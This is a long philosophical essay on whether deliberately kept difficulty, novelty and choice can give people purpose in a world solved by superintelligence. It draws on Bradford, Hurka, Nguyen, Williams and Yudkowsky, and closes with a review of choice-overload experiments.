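Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would say many of us have fake jobs and are playing games to entertain ourselves. He hoped that the jobs of a thousand years from now would look very fake to us, and had no doubt that they would feel important to the people doing them. The people in the vision of Suits's Grasshopper also had absorbing work, but couldn't bear to learn that it was a game. The farmer would be wrong about many of today's jobs. An accountant's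 clients, for example, pay her because they need their accounts done and have no easier way to get them done.

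## Is difficulty kept on purpose self-defeating?

An accountant's clients need their accounts done, so she has a reason to get the sums right. In a solved world nobody would need the accounts, and anyone who wanted to keep her striving would have to find her a task with a result that nobody needed. It is then hard to see why she should care whether she succeeds. A critic of built-in difficulty can turn this into a general argument:

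1. Striving is worthwhile only if it brings about a result that matters apart from the striving.
2. In a solved world, machines secure every such result whether or not anyone strives.
3. So in a solved world no striving brings about a result of that kind.
4. So striving there is worthless.

The argument works only if "brings about" means that the result would not have happened without the striving. A man who digs a well beside a working tap gets water, but he would have had water anyway. If "brings about" meant only that his digging produced some water, the tap wouldn't make the digging pointless.

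A designer could stop the machines from guaranteeing some results, so that people's effort mattered again. But if people can then lose something valuable, the designer has allowed a loss it could have prevented, like a town that leaves the railing off its harbour wall. If they can't, the challenge is a pretence, and people who realise this may stop trying.

### A climber who could have flown

Suppose Hanna is at Everest base camp, and a helicopter there will take her to the summit for free. (This is barely possible today. In *Games, constraints, and the humanly possible*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, EKR reports knowing of one helicopter flight to the summit.) If striving is worth only as much as its result, she should take the helicopter, because climbing would waste weeks of effort.

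The philosopher Gwen Bradford disagrees. In *Featured Philosop-her*, a summary of her book *Achievement*, Bradford (2016) points out that being on top of a mountain has no value in itself. Yet climbing Everest is a great achievement, and flying to the top hardly is. A critic might answer that the climb itself is the valuable result. According to *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji 2018), Bradford replies that anyone who explains what is so good about the climb will mention courage, strength or tenacity, and so will be talking about its difficulty.

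For Bradford, an achievement is a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in some product. She thinks it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. Reason is one, and she adds the will, which people use most when something is hard. Hanna needs both to get up the mountain, while a passenger needs very little of either.

Bradford's theory seems to give people a reason to wash their clothes by hand with a washboard, and she partly accepts this. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and she thinks hobbies show what people consider worth doing for its own sake. She adds that most of us have stronger reasons to do other things, such as meeting our obligations and pursuing more valuable achievements. In a solved world many of those obligations would be gone, so people would have fewer reasons to do something else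 instead. Some readers will count this against her theory, but someone who loves old laundry methods and has a thousand free years isn't obviously making a mistake by washing clothes this way.

Thomas Hurka, in his half of the paper with Tasioulas, explains the value of difficulty differently. He starts from Nozick's experience machine, which would stimulate people's brains to give them any experience they wanted. Someone connected to it might believe she was climbing Everest while she lay still. Hurka thinks she lacks a proper connection with reality because she has neither knowledge, in which a person's mind fits the world, nor achievement, in which a person makes the world fit her mind. He values a principle that explains many facts more than he values separate facts, and likewise values a goal more when someone reaches it through many smaller ones.

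Hurka counts this by giving each goal that someone reaches one unit of value, plus one for every other goal that served as a means to it. Suppose Hanna sets up two camps, doing two jobs for each, and uses the camps to reach the summit. The jobs are worth 1 each, the camps 3 each and the summit 7, which makes 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7. If she flies to the summit instead, reaching it is worth 1. If she climbs but a storm turns her back just below the summit, her total is 10. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a trivial goal can be worth a lot to someone who reaches it by a difficult route.

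Hurka also thinks that when something is good, it is good to love it for what makes it good. In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?* (2019), he says that a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride. If Hanna refuses because she wants the climb to be hard, she has this further good, which a guide who climbs only for the wages lacks. In the other half of the joint paper, Tasioulas argues that the main good internal to games is play rather than achievement, and *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both. If either view is right, Hanna has a reason to climb even if Hurka overrates difficulty.

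Bradford's theory, at least, seems to let a designer improve people's lives just by putting obstacles in their way. Hirji shows the problem with an example adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school, is free to write, and produces masterpieces. Judith has to do housework and marry against her will, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If effort is what counts, Judith's achievement may be greater than William's, and greater than it would have been if she had faced fewer obstacles and written better poems. Hirji finds this hard to believe. Even if they struggle equally, William struggles with the writing, whereas Judith mostly struggles to get the chance to write.

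On Hirji's view, then, a designer should take away housework and leave sonnets hard to write. Making Hanna fill in a long form at every camp would take effort without making the climb better. Hirji also thinks people fully express some capacities, such as creative ones, only by making something good. A machine that wrote better sonnets wouldn't stop Judith from writing good ones.

### Wanting to win only while the game lasts

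The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen can defend Hanna without assuming that difficulty is good in itself. *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen 2019) distinguishes achievement play, in which people want to win or want what winning brings, from striving play, in which they take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen played racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. If a professional had offered free lessons to him alone, he could reasonably have refused, because he would have started winning too easily and spoiled the games. He had to try wholeheartedly to win during each game, even though he had no wish between games to win more often.

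Nguyen also climbs, and he best remembers the climbs where his movements felt precise and graceful. Dancing alone with headphones on can feel graceful too, but on a rock face he has to move precisely to get up at all. He thinks a player can notice a special kind of harmony when her abilities are only just enough for the task. She can't have that experience if the task is too easy.

If Hanna is a striving player, the helicopter is like the racquetball lessons. It would get her to the summit but take away her reason for wanting to go there. If she is an achievement player who wants to have climbed Everest, she should also refuse, because flying to the summit wouldn't count as climbing it. If she only wants a photograph from the top, she should take the helicopter.

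The theories differ more about failure. If the storm turns Hanna back, she loses what Hurka counts as most valuable. Bradford could say that she exercised her will as much as if she had got there, although she didn't complete the achievement. If she is a striving player, she might still have got everything she came for. How much people would lose by failing in a designed challenge therefore depends partly on why they took it up.

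Mountaineering has already undergone a small version of the change that critics worry about. Tenzing Norgay and Edmund Hillary first climbed Everest in 1953, using bottled oxygen and teams of porters. As techniques improved, ordinary people without much experience could reach the summit. EKR describes how the best climbers then made it harder for themselves. Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed it without bottled oxygen in 1978, and Messner did so alone in 1980. On El Capitan, a cliff in California, the first climbers put their weight on bolts and pitons. Later climbers used ropes only for safety, and in 2017 Alex Honnold used no rope.

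EKR thinks the first ascent and Messner's solo climb were much more alike than different, because both were at the limit of what people could do. This is good evidence that people can keep pursuing a goal after an easier way to reach it appears. It is weaker evidence about a solved world, because these climbers could become famous and were risking their lives, and the designer of such a world might provide neither condition.

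### What automation takes away

Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won eighteen world titles at the board game Go, lost a match 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, saying that he wouldn't be at the top even if he became number one. AlphaGo hadn't changed the rules of Go or made Lee any worse at it, so someone who played only for the struggle could have continued. But Lee apparently wanted to be the best player, human or machine, and a machine can make that impossible for any human.

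In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) use Lee's despair to introduce an argument about jobs. They judge an achievement by the value of its result, how far that result came from the person's actions rather than luck, how much effort, time and stress it took, and how voluntary it was. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three, leaving what they call an achievement gap. A worker who maintains the machines plays only a supporting part in what they make, like a musician's road crew. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm has little to work out for himself.

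Danaher and Nyholm add that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. This is probably the best support for the argument from self-defeat, because a designer of challenges makes tasks harder than they need to be. But they also count running a marathon as an achievement, although a taxi would be quicker, so they can't think that every avoidable difficulty is arbitrary. Whether a difficulty is arbitrary seems to depend on what the person is trying to do.

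A hypothetical doctor, Vera, spends ten years finding a treatment that machines already supply to everyone who needs it. We can use Danaher and Nyholm's four tests to compare her work with Hanna's climb.

| | Vera's treatment | Hanna's climb |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | Patients gain nothing new | Small, as it always was |
| Her contribution | She found it, but patients recover without her | She got herself to the top |
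| Cost to her | Ten years that curing people didn't require | Weeks of effort, without which it wouldn't be a climb |
| Voluntariness | She chose to do it | She chose to do it |

The helicopter takes nothing away from Hanna on any of the four. Even with the machines, Vera has done a difficult piece of work well, which has some value on Bradford's and Hurka's theories. But the machines remove what most people would consider the point of medical research.

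Hurka accepts that this is a real loss. He thinks that even if freeing a nation from oppression and winning a chess tournament were equally complex and difficult, freeing the nation would be the greater achievement in itself, as well as more useful. He says we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov or Tiger Woods. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends his life working to save Venice. If Venice survives because of him, even after his death, his life was better than if the city had been destroyed. People who could cure every disease by pushing a button could still go through the procedures of medicine, but they couldn't have "the distinctive good of producing intrinsic goods that would not otherwise exist".

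Hurka doesn't conclude that such a world would be worse than ours. He draws a comparison with the philosopher G. E. Moore's point that the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain. Such compassion is good, but it would be perverse to hurt people so that others could feel it. Vera may reasonably be both sad and glad that nobody needs her research any more.

Danaher and Nyholm suggest several ways to respond to achievement gaps. Employers could emphasize other good things about work, such as learning skills and having colleagues, or encourage pride in what a team achieves. Workers in an automated furniture factory could carve their own designs on the finished tables, which some customers would value. People could also look for achievement outside work, where they would be freer to choose what to do. Danaher and Nyholm admit that machines may create gaps there too. If the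 comparison between Vera and Hanna is right, the activities most at risk are those people do for a useful result, such as volunteering at a food bank.

### Results that no machine can secure

The argument from self-defeat also assumes that machines can secure every result that matters, but some results require a particular person to achieve them. No machine can make it true that Hanna climbed Everest herself, that a student worked out a proof without hearing the answer, or that a chess player beat someone who was trying to win. A machine also cannot make amends or earn friends' trust on a person's behalf.

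This isn't enough to make them valuable. One of Hurka's examples of trivial knowledge is the number of grains of sand on seven beaches. Someone who counted them could truthfully say that no machine had done it for her, but few people would think she had spent her years well. If having climbed Everest oneself is worth more, it is presumably because the climb was difficult in a way that took skill. A critic who sees no value in difficulty will see none in having overcome it oneself, so these examples give him no separate reason to change his mind.

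Reconciling with someone matters apart from the effort it takes, and a superintelligence can't do it for you. Suppose Hanna missed her brother's wedding to go climbing, and he hasn't spoken to her since. A superintelligence could write her a perfect apology and tell her the best time to ring. But it couldn't apologise on her behalf, and if it altered his brain so that he stopped being angry, he wouldn't have forgiven her. Their reconciliation depends on what she does, so it is a counterexample to the argument that difficulty kept on purpose is self-defeating, even if difficulty itself has no value.

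Results like this are important enough, since many people would give up a summit or a career to be on good terms with a brother. But they don't help the designer very much because, like the purposes Bostrom calls natural, they arise without a designer. It would be monstrous to arrange family quarrels so that people had something to make up for. Someone without close friends or relatives would also have few such results. And they don't replace Vera's lost chance to help strangers who had never heard of her.

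### Purposes that disappear when people aim at them

Even if striving can be worthwhile in a solved world, people might be unable to find purpose in it once they go looking for purpose. Mill thought that most people find happiness only by aiming at something else. Elster's chapter *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes a class of mental and social states that come about only as by-products of actions with other aims. Spontaneity is one of them, because a person who is trying to be spontaneous is already failing. In an earlier article of the same title (1981), Elster compares a writer who wants posterity to remember him as a diarist of unrivalled sincerity to someone who wants to be well known as an anonymous donor.

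Such states are often desirable, so people keep trying to produce them, which Elster calls the moral fallacy of by-products. The intellectual fallacy is to notice such a state and assume that somebody must have produced it deliberately. A sense of purpose may be another such state. Lifeboat crews feel needed because they are trying to stop people from drowning. If they had joined in order to feel needed, and kept checking whether they did, the feeling would probably be weaker. A designer who founded lifeboat crews to give people a purpose might fail for the same reason.

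But Elster's problem is much less serious when one person sets the conditions and another acts in them. Ordering guests to be spontaneous doesn't work, because a guest who obeys isn't being spontaneous. A good host instead puts on music and pushes the furniture back, and the guests dance because they like the song, even though the host planned for them to dance. Similarly, the inventor of a party game may want people to laugh, while the players are only trying to win.

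One person can fill both roles at different times. Nguyen chose racquetball for his health, then forgot about his health while he chased the ball. Elisabeth Camp, discussing his work, notes that this is fairly ordinary, since people take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for health or company. In Nguyen's view, striving play requires more, because players often have to stop thinking about their reason for playing, though they can still know what it is.

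What people know about how someone else arranged things can matter, though. Suppose a superintelligence lets a village's footbridge rot so that the villagers will have to mend it together. If it would secretly repair the bridge at the last moment, their work doesn't affect whether the bridge gets repaired, much as with the AI that would have made up any shortfall in a person's earnings. If it won't step in, the repair does depend on them. They may enjoy the work even after they learn why the bridge was left to rot, as pupils can enjoy a sum when the teacher already has the answer. But the villagers can't easily think that the superintelligence needs them to mend the bridge, just as no pupil thinks the teacher needs her to find the answer.

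People who know that a difficulty was kept on purpose can usually still become absorbed in it or laugh, but they may not feel needed, because that feeling depends on believing that someone needs them. The people in the Grasshopper's closing vision could feel that their work was vital only by persuading themselves that it was. Bostrom's artificial purposes can have the same weakness if people want them to feel necessary as well as interesting. A designer could protect the feeling by hiding what it had done, but that wouldn't help anyone who, like Yudkowsky, wants to affect what happens and not just believe that they do.

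### What a designer can answer

A designer who builds a hard climb allows Hanna to fail just below the summit and lose 7 of her 17 units, on Hurka's count. The designer can't prevent this by putting her on the summit, because a summit she reaches that way is worth 1 unit. It would have to make sure that she succeeded by climbing, perhaps by altering the mountain for each person so that everyone who tried hard got to the top. Hanna would still have to exert herself, and some people would prefer this arrangement. But she would never find out whether she could climb Everest, because each climber would be on a different mountain.

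That answer addresses only the loss of the achievement. If Hanna falls, the designer still has to justify not catching her, just as the town had to answer for its harbour wall. Some climbers would say that a fall without consequences isn't the challenge they wanted, so the dilemma remains for them.

The charge of pretence is weaker, because people can try in earnest when nothing important depends on the outcome. Nguyen's clearest examples are what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if people try to win and are most fun when they fail. In Twister, players try to keep their balance with their hands and feet on coloured spots, and the best moment is when everybody falls over. Falling on purpose would spoil it, although nobody minds losing. A challenge becomes a pretence when people have to believe something false to care about it, as Vera would if the designer falsely told her that patients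 were still waiting for her treatment.

The designer could instead let people fall ill so that Vera really did have patients waiting. This is no better than lighting fires to keep firefighters brave. Her treatment would only restore the health her patients had before, so only the doctors would benefit. This version of the objection stands, and it applies to any plan that creates a serious need so that people can meet it.

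What Vera should do depends on why she became a doctor. If she liked difficult diagnoses, she can work on old cases with the answers hidden, as people now solve chess problems, and the self-defeat argument gives her no reason to stop. If she did it because people were ill, the machines have done what she set out to do, and a designer could give her the same work again only by keeping people ill.

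## Can novelty and improvement last?

Vera could diagnose old cases for a long time, but if she lived for thousands of years, she might reach a point where each new file was one more example of something she already knew. John Stuart Mill feared that people would run out of new melodies in the same way. Every design that relies on fresh challenges faces this risk.

### The woman who lived to 342

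In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody has good reason to want to live forever. His example is EM (she has used several names with those initials), a character in a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. When she was 42, her father gave her a potion that stops ageing. At 342, she is bored by everything or indifferent to it. She refuses to take any more of the potion and dies.

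Williams thought people need categorical desires, which give them a reason to go on living. Wanting a dentist to fix a sore tooth isn't one, because it matters only if you are going to be alive anyway. Wanting to finish an opera can be. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. In an endless life, a person's character either stays much the same or keeps changing.
2. If it stays the same, she will eventually satisfy or wear out every categorical desire that someone like her can have, and she will be bored.
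3. If it changes enough to keep supplying new desires, the later person will care about things that mean nothing to her now, so she has no reason to look forward to that life as her own.
4. So neither kind of endless life is worth wanting.

EM's case is weak evidence for the second step, because loneliness could explain her coldness just as well as repetition does. She had to keep changing her name, the people she loved grew old and died, and nobody else was in her position.

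IEET, the website of a technology think tank, reports the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's point that the argument applies just as much to a very long life as to an endless one. EM had tired of life after 342 years, and medicine in a solved world could presumably keep people alive much longer than that.

### Pleasures people can repeat

In *Why Immortality is Not so Bad*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer (1994) defended endless life against Williams. According to the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer replied that Williams overlooked the difference between pleasures that exhaust themselves and pleasures that people can repeat. Someone afraid of heights may climb a mountain once, to prove that she can, and never want to climb it again. But people who have had enough good food or music for now usually want it again later, provided they space it out. If some pleasures never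 wear out, a person could keep returning to them without changing her character.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, also distinguish self-focused desires, such as wanting to eat a biscuit, from other-focused ones, such as wanting your child to enjoy it. Someone with many other-focused desires will have new things to want as long as she keeps meeting new people. But in a solved world, machines would already have met most of those people's needs.

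Ordinary experience supports Fischer up to a point. One of Yudkowsky's readers solved a Rubik's Cube at school, hardly touched one for a couple of decades, and had fun with it again when his wife gave him a new one. But nobody knows whether a pleasure would come back for the five-thousandth time. Bostrom's claim that a 162,330th cup of tea might be as good as an earlier one is a guess of the same sort. (His number is one higher than the count of Peer's table legs in *Permutation City*, presumably as a joke.)

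Williams asked for something that would make boredom unthinkable. Fischer answered that this is too strict, since nobody demands it of a life of ordinary length (reported in Burley 2009). The more cautious *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (*The Journal of Ethics*, 2022) argues that Fischer can't hold both that a life gets its meaning as a whole and that immortal lives would be recognizably like ours. The difficulty is presumably that an endless life never becomes a whole.

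Repeatable pleasures might keep Vera content, but they won't give her a new kind of case. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a more relevant reply, that a scientist who wants to know how the universe works may never fully satisfy that desire. It is hard to picture Vera learning everything, but Yudkowsky tried to give a better reason to think she never would.

### How learning uses up what is new

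In *Complex Novelty* (December 2008), Yudkowsky called Egan's passage about Peer, a character who makes table legs, "utterly horrifying". Peer had already contributed to group theory, written over three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years. Yudkowsky took this to imply that nothing better was left to do. One reader replied that Peer's software picks his passions at random, so making table legs may have been the next one it picked.

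Yudkowsky thought the last table leg was a problem because Peer learned nothing from it. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can learn a lot from her first one. She finds that some sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. Her second scrambled cube may still be hard, but she already has those ideas. Even a larger cube, or one in four dimensions, probably won't teach her anything as basic.

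What counts as new depends on how far a mind generalizes. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, which is more puzzles than a person could ever solve if she treats each one separately, but they are all the same solved puzzle once she has a general method.

This seems to imply that smarter people run out of fun sooner, and that Peer should lower his intelligence until every table leg surprises him. Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee can't enjoy a Rubik's Cube at all. Problems are fun when they are neither trivial nor impossible, and as a mind grows, some of the impossible ones become solvable. A mind of fixed size can have only finitely many thoughts, and what it learned would start to feel repetitive long before it had thought them all. A growing mind might outgrow most of its old problems before trying them.

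A growing mind can keep finding novelty only if new problems appear faster than it uses them up. Yudkowsky thought that even if the number of fun problems grew only as the square of a mind's size, there would be far more than anyone could handle. At that rate, if Peer's mind became ten times as large, he would have a hundred times as many problems. They would last ten times as long if he solved them ten times as fast as before, but only a tenth as long if he solved them a thousand times as fast. Yudkowsky's evidence that the supply of problems grows faster than the speed of solving them is mainly the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which covers only one of a great many possible increases in mind size.

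### What the Busy Beaver problem proves

Yudkowsky also looked for support in mathematics. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following rules for a fixed number of states. BB(N) is the largest number of steps that any machine with N states can take if it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. For one to four states, the values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians believed that BB(5) was 47,176,870, but this wasn't proved until 2024, by an online collaboration.

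No program can calculate BB(N) for every N. If one could, you could find out whether any machine ever stops by running it for BB(N) steps, because a machine still going after that will never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can settle this question for all machines. For a similar reason, any fixed set of reliable axioms can prove only a limited number of the values, so mathematicians who wanted to go on would always need new axioms.

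There are infinitely many mathematical truths that no single theory covers. Yudkowsky argued from this that there might also be infinitely many deep insights, though he called the argument suggestive rather than conclusive. It assumes that any truth that can't be derived from earlier ones is deep, but the result of a coin toss can't be derived from earlier tosses either, and it isn't a deep insight. The argument also requires unlimited time and computing power, which may not be available in our universe.

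Even if the supply of novelty is endless, people may not want it. In his 2002 web page *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky argued that one inexhaustible kind of fun was enough, and proposed solving complex new problems that break down into smaller ones. That is enough only for people who enjoy such problems. One reader of *Complex Novelty* found an eternity of proving useless theorems more horrifying than endless bliss.

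### Which repetitions should be boring

People could also stop needing novelty, as Peer did. Yudkowsky opposed this in *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009), where he named boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities he would least like the future to lose. He thought people shouldn't get bored with breathing, which is too simple to vary and which other activities depend on, or with changing their beliefs to fit the evidence, since that habit leads to endlessly different discoveries. He wanted novelty between these two extremes, in what people do and learn, and he didn't count playing the same level of a video game with slightly different colours as novel.

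Yudkowsky thought an intelligent being could lack anything like boredom. An AI that wanted only paperclips would search for better methods while searching was useful, then use the best one over and over. Evolution may have given people boredom because it led them to explore, which was useful, but he thought they now value novelty for itself.

The first reader to comment asked whether Yudkowsky's idea of boredom was the human one or just his own. The reader argued that plenty of people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car, they want it for the status. Another reader pointed to people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times. He added that people who need ever more complex games will use far more energy, and asked whether it would be fair to split the energy equally and let people content with the same game enjoy their half for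 longer.

### The arithmetic of steady growth

In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky asked whether life could keep improving fast enough to outpace hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people to get used to good things. If a life starts at level 1 and improves by a fraction *g* each year, its level after *t* years is (1 + *g*)ᵗ. Even at 1% a year, the level after 10,000 years is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁴³.

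Such improvement can't mean using more and more matter. If the good things in the first year took one kilogram of matter, those in the last year would take 1.6 × 10⁴³ kilograms, more than the Milky Way contains. Since nothing travels faster than light, nobody could even collect matter from the far side of the galaxy in that time.

Robin Hanson pointed out that an investment growing at 2% a year would multiply by more than 10¹⁰⁰ in 12,000 years. When Yudkowsky objected that the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, Hanson answered that he knew of no law limiting the economic value of an atom. Yudkowsky then supposed that value could grow as fast as the cube of a brain's size. For value to keep growing at 2% a year, the brain would have to grow tenfold every 350 years. Even starting from a single atom, it would use up all the atoms in the observable universe in about 28,000 years.

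The result is very different if each year adds a fixed amount, say 1% of the starting level:

| Time | Grows by 1% a year | Adds 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 years | About 21,000 | 11 |
| 10,000 years | About 1.6 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

A universe could easily supply the right-hand column, but people might stop noticing the gains. By Weber's law, people notice a change in something like brightness or weight only if it is at least a certain fraction of the present level. If the same is true of the quality of a life, how good the life feels grows with the logarithm of its quality.

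Suppose the smallest gain people notice is 1%. If life improves by 1% a year, they notice one improvement every year. With fixed additions, the level doubles from 1 to 2 in the first century, and they notice about 70 improvements. In the last century it rises from 100 to 101, and they notice one. Over the whole 10,000 years they notice about 464 improvements instead of 10,000. The logarithm therefore makes it harder for life to keep feeling steadily better, because each equal step in feeling requires a larger addition than the one before.

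Weber's law describes the senses, however, and it isn't obvious that improvements in a life can be measured as percentages. A poet can write a better sonnet every year without using more ink, and we can rank her sonnets without saying by what percentage each one improves on the last. A mind of fixed size could improve for a very long time if improvement only means that each year ranks above the one before. Improvement by a fixed percentage requires a definition of what the numbers measure. Yudkowsky noted that a digital brain could use 64 bits to record pleasures up to 10³⁰⁸ times as great, but he didn't know whether a larger number would be a greater pleasure.

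Another reason he expected minds to need more room was that a growing mind collects memories. Larger minds might also form larger memories, so a brain might have to grow by a percentage each year to hold them. If a fixed addition each year were enough, people might live until the end of the universe, and even have children at a steady rate.

A mind that grows for that long faces the other half of Williams's dilemma, since it may no longer care about anything it cares about now. Yudkowsky imagined thousands of successive selves, ending with one the size of a galaxy. He said he only wanted to live one more day, and that tomorrow he would want the same again. Each self can then look forward to becoming the next, as a ten-year-old can look forward to being eleven. Williams would object that today's person still has no reason to care about the last self, but she doesn't need one if she can decide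 as she goes along whether to continue, as EM could.

At the end of the post, Yudkowsky considered studies suggesting that genes largely fix how happy people are. If so, better surroundings would never help for long. In this case he set aside his rule of changing surroundings before minds, and said he would delete the genetic limit "without a qualm". One reader did not want this change because he thought his low spirits made him create things.

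### Hoping for good surprises

Another way to make improvements matter to people is to keep them from seeing them all in advance. In "Justified Expectation of Pleasant Surprises", Yudkowsky complained about a computer game that began by showing him every ability he could later acquire. He asked readers to imagine two worlds where people gain abilities as they age, one where everybody discusses these abilities openly and another where older people refuse to discuss some of them. He felt more eager to live in the second, because he would have to stay alive to find out what came next. He wanted people to have good reason, mostly from past experience, to expect pleasant surprises.

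He had no experiment to support this, and many readers preferred the first world. Game designers told him that players who can't see what is coming make choices they regret, and that planning is much of the fun. Alicorn's scream was about the same law. One suggested compromise was to let people see only the next stage or two.

Secrecy bothers people partly because someone is keeping the secret. Nobody resents an explorer's ignorance of a coast that hasn't been mapped. But if a superintelligence already has a map, the explorer remains ignorant only because she hasn't looked at it or because the superintelligence won't show her.

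### New to a person and new to the world

A discovery can be new to the person who makes it or new to the world. The philosopher Margaret Boden drew the same distinction for creative ideas. A boy who works out for himself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had an idea that is new to him, although geometers had it more than two thousand years ago.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers whether the most interesting discoveries come early and are then used up. People can discover evolution only once, and few truths that important may remain. The same may be true within a single life. A small child learns that things still exist when she can't see them and that other people have minds, and hardly anything she learns as an adult will change her view of the world as much. Later centuries could then bring many new facts but few important ones. Bostrom treats interest as only one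 of several values, so a decline in it needn't ruin utopia.

The child's discoveries were new only to her. If they are among the most interesting that anyone makes, being first in history can't be what makes a discovery interesting. This is good news for most people, who never discover anything new to the world. They would have plenty left to learn. Someone who read a book a week for 10,000 years would get through 520,000, less than half a percent of the roughly 130 million that Google counted in 2010. Many of these books would repeat the same lessons, but machines that made every first discovery would keep adding better ones.

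A reader of *Complex Novelty* thought this wouldn't be enough. He expected that people would one day copy insights directly from one brain to another. Learning would then require no effort, and choosing to learn the slow way would bring no real victory, so only discoveries new to everyone would be fun. He doubted that nature contained enough of these for everyone, and he saw no more point in solving an arbitrary mathematical problem than in carving another table leg.

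He was right that learning something slowly doesn't make you the first to know it. But the boy with the triangle understands more than he did before, even if others understood it first. Machines would take away priority, the chance to add to what is known. That would be a serious loss to mathematicians who want to prove what nobody has proved, and a larger library wouldn't make up for it.

A superintelligence could leave some questions untried for a mathematician to work on. If she then found a proof, she would be the first to have it. By Yudkowsky's rule about curing cancer, the machine should leave only questions whose answers nobody urgently needs. It would have to judge which those were without working out the answers, and it might be wrong.

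## Experiments on difficulty, help and easy ways out

Yudkowsky thought that the temptation to take an easy way out, such as asking a superintelligence for the answer to a mathematical problem, harms people even when they resist it. A mathematician can't face that temptation if the superintelligence has never worked out the answer. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky appealed to experiments on choice, willpower and loss to support this view. He admitted that he hadn't read the book he began with, Barry Schwartz's *The Paradox of Choice* (2004), and described one of the experiments from memory. Researchers have since repeated much of this work with far more people, and only some of the results have held up.

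### Too many jams

In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on having too many options. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who came to it a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display drew more shoppers, but 3% of them used the coupon, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, people who picked a chocolate from a choice of 30 were less satisfied than people who picked from 6 (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale). When the researchers offered them a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, 12% of those who had picked from 30 accepted, compared with 48% of those who had picked from 6.

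These are large effects, but they come from 249 shoppers and 67 people eating chocolates. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments in which 5,036 participants chose among things such as wines, charities and dating partners. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. The average harm from a large set was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, so the extra options made almost no difference on average. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. Published papers reported harm from large sets more often than unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured the surprising result.

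The experiments still differed by more than chance would easily explain. People who knew what they liked tended to do better with more options. Yudkowsky had suggested that a luxury car looks worse beside one that is faster, one that is cheaper and one that uses less fuel, and two of the experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues included support this. People choosing from 30 pencils were about as satisfied as people choosing from 6 when the pencils differed in only one respect, but much less satisfied, by 0.81 standard deviations, when the pencils differed in six. A test with music players gave a similar result, but both experiments were small and the choices were hypothetical.

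*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 results from 7,202 people. It found that choice overload is more likely when the options are complex, the decision is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they mainly want to choose with little effort. The overall harm from having more options was statistically significant once the analysis accounted for these conditions.

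The two reviews may not conflict. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a point that varies with the person and the task, then falls. Suppose a researcher compares sets of 6 and 30 options, and people are happier the closer a set is to their ideal size. If the ideal is 10, the researcher will find overload, but if it is 25, people will prefer the larger set. If it is 18, both sets are equally far from it, so the researcher will find no difference, even though people would be happier with 18 options. Combining such experiments could give an average effect near zero even if overload is real.

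Outside the laboratory, having too little choice may be the more common problem. *Choice Deprivation, Choice Overload, and Satisfaction with Choices Across Six Nations* (Reutskaja et al., 2022) surveyed 7,436 people about six kinds of choice. In most countries, people usually wanted more options than they had, and only Americans commonly reported having too many. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, Russians reported overload 6% of the time and Indians 5%. Too little choice was also associated with more dissatisfaction than too much. Two of the survey's authors, Iyengar and Schwartz, had helped make choice overload famous.

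*Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, a mental health experiment, compared people offered one self-care exercise with people offered 4 or 16. Those with a choice seemed more likely to do an exercise and were more satisfied with their decision. This counts against designs that give people only one approved option, even a good one.

Extra options can therefore hurt people, as Yudkowsky said, but he was wrong if he thought they do so in general. A superintelligence could also change the conditions that cause overload. A woman choosing among a thousand crafts could ask it to describe five that differ in ways she cares about, and see the rest whenever she liked. It would influence her choice somewhat, but she would have more say than if it had hidden the other 995.

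### The cost of refusing a cookie

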